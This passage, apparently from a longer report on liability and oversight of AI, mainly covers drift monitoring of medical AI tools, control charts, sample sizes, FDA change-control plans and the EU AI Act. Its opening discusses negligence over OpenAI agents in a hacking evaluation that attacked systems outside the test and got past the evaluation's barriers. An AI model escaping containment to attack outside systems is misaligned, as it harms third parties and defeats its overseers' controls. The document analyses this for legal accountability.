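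In negligence cases, a claimant generally has to show that the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a careful company would have expected this kind of harm, though not the exact sequence of events. By that standard, a court would ask whether a careful developer testing how well agents can hack would have expected some of them to attack systems outside the test, and would have contained them better. It would not matter that OpenAI could not have predicted which platform its agents would attack.

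There is a reasonable case that it would, because an evaluation of hacking skill encourages behaviour that can defeat the evaluation's own barriers. A developer could answer that it had barriers, and that agents can get round them in ways that seem obvious only in hindsight. In a 1975 study of hindsight, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who knew the ending judged it more likely than those who did not, and were mostly unaware that the knowledge had influenced them.

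Every incident investigation is prone to hindsight bias, because the investigator starts from the outcome. The best protection is evidence from before the event, such as the company's risk assessments, its staff's warnings and its records of earlier incidents. Waymo, for instance, might have argued in April that it could not have foreseen its cars driving past closed ramps into construction zones, but it could no longer argue this by October, after a recall for the same behaviour.

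## Monitoring performance and controlling changes after release

Incident reports cover only the failures somebody notices. If an AI tool that reads scans goes from missing one cancer in ten to missing one in seven, there may be no report, because each missed tumour looks like an ordinary miss. To find this kind of decline, somebody has to keep measuring the tool's accuracy while doctors use it. The maker may then have to change the tool, and the regulator has to decide whether the changed tool needs a new review.

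### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

The quickest check for drift compares the tool's inputs with the data its maker tested it on. Software can track the brightness of the images, the age of the patients and the model of the scanner without waiting for a diagnosis. But a change in the inputs does not always make the tool less accurate. In 2024, Ali Kore and colleagues studied about 239,000 chest X-rays and found that the arrival of COVID-19 changed the images detectably, while the classifier they tested stayed about as accurate as before. The check can also miss a problem when the images look the same but indicate a different disease. If a new virus produces the same shadows as bacterial pneumonia, a tool that looks for bacterial pneumonia will raise false alarms.

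A hospital can also monitor the tool's outputs, usually the share of patients it flags. The excessive call-backs in the London mammography trial showed up this way within about two weeks. In 2021 the Michigan researchers who had tested Epic's sepsis model counted its alerts at 24 hospitals around the start of the pandemic and found that the share of patients with an alert had risen from 9% to 21%. Some of that increase was probably correct, because hospitals had postponed routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. A jump in alerts is a reason to investigate, but it does not show that the tool has got worse.

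Monitoring outputs is also a poor way to detect missed cases. The tool in the earlier two-clinic example flags 108 of every 1,000 patients where 1% are ill. If its sensitivity fell from 90% to 60%, it would flag 105. Chance alone moves the total by about ten, so nobody monitoring that total would notice that the tool had started missing four in ten ill patients.

Only confirmed outcomes, such as biopsy results, can show whether a model's predictions are still accurate, and the hospital also has to choose the right measure of accuracy. In 2017 Sharon Davis and colleagues used nine years of American veterans' hospital records to test models that predict kidney injury. The models still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. A hospital that checked only the ranking would have missed this, and a doctor who treated every patient above a 20%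 predicted risk would have treated more and more people unnecessarily.

### A control chart for call-backs

Call-back rates vary from week to week, so a clinic needs a rule for deciding when a change is too large to be due to chance. Factories have used *control charts* for this since the 1920s.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 women a week. It first measures the tool's call-back rate during a period when the tool was working well, say 5%. It then calculates how much the weekly rate varies by chance, which gives a standard deviation of

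√(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 0.7 percentage points

The clinic draws a line at 5% and limits three standard deviations below and above it, at about 2.9% and 7.1%. Each week it plots the new rate. If the point falls outside the limits, the clinic looks for a cause, such as a new scanner or a software update.

With these limits, chance alone sets off an alarm about once in seven years. A jump to 11% would almost certainly cross the upper limit in the first week, but a rise to 6% would take about three months on average. Limits at two standard deviations would catch the smaller rise in about three weeks, but would also set off a false alarm about once every five months.

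With a running total, the clinic can detect small changes sooner and with fewer false alarms. Each week, it adds the number of call-backs above 53, or subtracts the shortfall, and keeps the total from falling below zero. If the clinic investigates only when the total reaches 35, it can expect a false alarm roughly once a decade. At a call-back rate of 6%, the total grows by about seven a week and reaches 35 in five or six weeks.

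False alarms matter more for a hospital with many tools. If it keeps 200 weekly charts with limits at three standard deviations, it will get a false alarm about every two weeks by chance, and the staff may stop investigating alarms.

### How many cases it takes to see a decline

A chart of sensitivity needs far more patients than a chart of call-backs, because only ill patients count. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a tool's sensitivity has fallen from *p*₀ to *p*₁. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. The number of confirmed cases it needs is

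*n* = [(1.645 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

where 1.645 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. For a fall from 90% to 85%, this gives about 250 cases. At 90% the tool would miss about 25 of them and at 85% about 38, and the hospital would raise the alarm at around 33. If 1% of patients are ill, finding 250 cases means following 25,000 patients.

| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Confirmed cases needed | Patients, if 1% are ill |
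|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70 | 7,000 |
| 85% | 250 | 25,000 |
| 88% | 1,470 | 147,000 |

The clinic that screens 1,000 women a week would take almost six months to screen 25,000. The missed cancers could then take another year to be discovered. By that time, a tool that detects 85% of cancers would have missed nearly 40 more than one that detects 90%.

A small hospital with 2,500 such patients a year would need ten years, so in practice hospitals have to pool their results. But pooling can hide a failure at one hospital. If the tool's sensitivity fell from 90% to 50% at one of 20 equally busy hospitals, the pooled figure would fall only to 88%. It is probably sensible for hospitals to pool outcomes while each monitors its own inputs and call-backs.

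### When the tool's advice changes the outcome

For some tools, waiting does not solve the problem, because doctors act on the advice and this can change the outcome. Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment. The tool flags 80 of them, and prompt antibiotics prevent sepsis in 40 of those. The records then show 60 cases of sepsis, of which the tool flagged 40. Its apparent sensitivity is 67%, although it flagged 80% of the patients who needed early treatment. The 40 patients whose sepsis was prevented are also recorded as false alarms.

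This gets worse if the maker retrains the tool on those records, because the tool learns to rate patients like the 40 as low risk. Screening has a similar problem. Women the tool flags get biopsies and most others do not, so the clinic finds out about false alarms quickly but missed cancers slowly or never.

A hospital can reduce the bias by fully examining a random sample of patients whom the tool did not flag. This is expensive when illness is rare, since a sample of 1,000 women might contain one missed cancer or none. The hospital could also hide the tool's advice for a random group of patients and compare the predictions with what happened. This keeps the advice from influencing the outcomes, but withholding it is hard to justify if it helps people. A new version is easier to test because the maker can run it alongside the old one before any doctor sees its output, although treatment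 prompted by the old version still affects the results.

### How many hospitals check

In a January 2025 *Health Affairs* paper, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey and found that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% said they had tested the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% said they had tested them for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients, Healthcare Dive reported. The testing figures are easy to misread because they exclude hospitals that didn't use predictive models.

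The figures for 2024 look much better. ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, from the US government's health technology office, puts the share of users that check accuracy at 82%, with 74% checking for bias and 79% monitoring models after introducing them. But these totals include hospitals that check only a few of their models. The share that checked all or most of them was lower:

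| Hospitals checking all or most models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% |
| Performance after introduction | Not asked | 58% |

The earlier study's 61% and 44% are close to the 2023 column, so the real improvement was about eight percentage points for accuracy and 13 for bias. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the same figures from the same surveys but still describes evaluation practices as limited.

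Even the lower figures may overstate how much monitoring takes place. Hospitals reported on their own practices, only about half of them answered in 2024, and a "yes" could mean anything from a monthly control chart to one look at last year's results. Another 18% of users did not know whether their hospital monitored its models after introducing them. The questions also cover models for billing and scheduling, where an error is unlikely to hurt anyone.

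Hospitals with high operating margins and those in larger groups were more likely to check accuracy and bias, according to Healthcare Dive. The hospitals with the fewest resources for checking are often the smallest, so they would also have trouble collecting enough cases.

Hospitals also have more AI to check. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. There is no simple equivalent of sensitivity for these drafts, because a note can be wrong in many ways. Somebody has to compare the note with what the patient said.

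### Whether monitoring needs its own rules

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) on AI devices in real use contains six sets of questions, including what data companies use, what should trigger a closer review, and how companies respond when performance declines. The agency was most interested in methods that hospitals already use on a large scale. It proposed no rules, but respondents disagreed about whether it should.

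Device makers mostly opposed a separate system for monitoring AI-assisted devices. *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, quotes two trade groups, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association. They point out that the FDA's quality rules already require every maker to gather feedback, handle complaints, deal with products that don't meet requirements and make improvements. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, adds that makers already collect device logs. A separate system would duplicate this work, and small companies would find the cost hardest to bear.

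The American Hospital Association (AHA) wants the FDA to adapt its incident reports to AI. The current form has categories for malfunction, injury and death, but nowhere to record risks particular to AI, such as drift, bias or invented content. In February 2026 the AHA also asked for standards that apply to AI tools after hospitals start using them. Hospitals have a stake in these requests because they tend to end up doing the work that makers do not do.

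The makers are right that the existing rules are broad enough to cover drift. But a maker can satisfy them mainly by responding to complaints, and people don't report errors they haven't noticed. Better report forms would not reveal those errors either. Finding a five-point fall in sensitivity takes hundreds of confirmed cases from several hospitals, and the maker usually does not hold those records. A rule would have to specify who supplies the outcome data, who pays to collect it and how large a decline the monitoring must be able to detect. The FDA might be able to set these requirements within the quality rules, so the two sides may disagree less than they seem to. The Health Innovation Alliance, which also wants the FDA to use its existing tools, would accept compulsory studies after release for high-risk devices.

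It is less clear whether the FDA has the legal power to go further. Congress ordered the agency to report on what changes to its powers, if any, it needs to oversee AI devices in use, according to the Congressional Research Service. The report was due 90 days after the agency's 2026 budget became law. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended in 2024 that the FDA identify such changes.

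The FDA's most relevant guidance is still a draft, and even the final version will be a recommendation. The draft, published in January 2025, covers AI devices from design to use and recommends that developers have a plan for monitoring performance after release. The official notice described it as "not final nor is it for implementation". Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA put the final version on its second-priority list for fiscal 2026 and moved it to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

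In an August discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the FDA (2026) again asked about monitoring after release. It received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### Changes the FDA approves in advance

A hospital that finds drift usually needs the maker to change the tool. The FDA reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterward. A significant change normally requires a new application, which discourages makers from fixing a tool that drifts every year.

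In 2022 Congress gave makers an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*. The maker describes future changes in its original application and, if the FDA authorises the plan, can introduce them without applying again. The FDA published guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024 and, according to Yoo's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025), a new final version on 18 August 2025. The guidance covers all three main routes to market.

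FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that manufacturers describe the planned change, set out a protocol for making it, and assess its benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a mammography tool might plan to retrain it so that it also works with a second model of scanner. The protocol would cover collecting the new images, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update. Because retraining could make the tool worse on the old scanner, the protocol should include tests on both scanners.

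If the retrained tool passes, the maker can release it and tell users what has changed. If it fails, the old version stays in use. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that a change outside the plan may still need a new application. For example, a plan for new scanners would not let the maker sell the tool as a replacement for the radiologist.

How well a plan protects patients depends on how good its tests are. Suppose the protocol lets an update through unless its sensitivity is significantly below 90% in a test on 250 cancers. By the earlier calculation, a version with a sensitivity of 85% would pass one time in five. The FDA could instead ask the maker to show that sensitivity is above 85%. With about 280 cancers, a version at 85% would then pass only one time in 20, while a version at 90% would pass four times in five. The maker would need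 30 more cases and some updates would fail, but that seems reasonable in exchange for skipping a new review.

Small losses in performance could also add up over successive updates, as with chains of predicates, unless the maker compared every update with the version the FDA authorised. The 2022 law includes a similar safeguard by allowing competitors to use only the version from before the planned changes as a predicate.

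The plan also covers only changes the maker can foresee, and no test can remove that limit. A maker can plan for new scanners, but in 2018 it could hardly have planned for a pandemic. It could still plan a general response to drift, such as adjusting the threshold whenever the call-back rate crosses a control limit, provided it can show in advance how it would check the new threshold.

### Monitoring and modification under the AI Act

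Article 72 of the European AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and to use them to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The provider must include a monitoring plan in the technical documentation. Companies and public bodies that use the system must also monitor it according to the instructions and pass relevant information to the provider. Makers of medical devices can combine the monitoring required of them as providers with what they already do under the Medical Device Regulation.

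This partly solves the problem of who holds the outcomes, because a hospital would have a duty to cooperate. But Article 72 sets no minimum sample and does not define what counts as a decline. The monitoring only has to be proportionate to the technology and its risks. A provider could therefore plot the share of patients flagged each month, never check a single diagnosis, and argue that it had complied. An authority could reject that argument, but it would find little in the text to support its decision. As with incident reporting, the duty will have little practical effect until the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply.

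The Act also requires a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*, a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications. A maker could probably use much of the same plan for the FDA and for Europe.

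However, not every plan would be checked independently. The FDA reviews the plan before authorising it. In Europe, a notified body would review the plan for most AI in medical devices, but most makers of stand-alone systems assess their own, so they would write the plan, approve it and later decide whether a change fell within it.

The definition also leaves unclear whether a change that improves compliance requires a new assessment. Suppose a hiring tool has become less accurate and its provider releases an unplanned fix that restores the original accuracy. A cautious lawyer might call for a new assessment because the fix affects compliance, even if only by improving it. If authorities read the rule that way, providers would have a reason to delay repairs. Authorities would do better to read the rule as covering changes that create a new risk of falling short of the requirements. Many repairs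 can create such a risk, as Waymo's August 2025 update did when it made cars pass school buses.

The definition also matters to hospitals, because under Article 25 anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. A hospital that retrained a tool on its own patients' data, as Epic advised for its sepsis model, could become responsible for the conformity assessment and the monitoring plan unless the maker had planned for local retraining from the start. Without such planning, the law may discourage hospitals from making the change that would best suit the tool to their patients.
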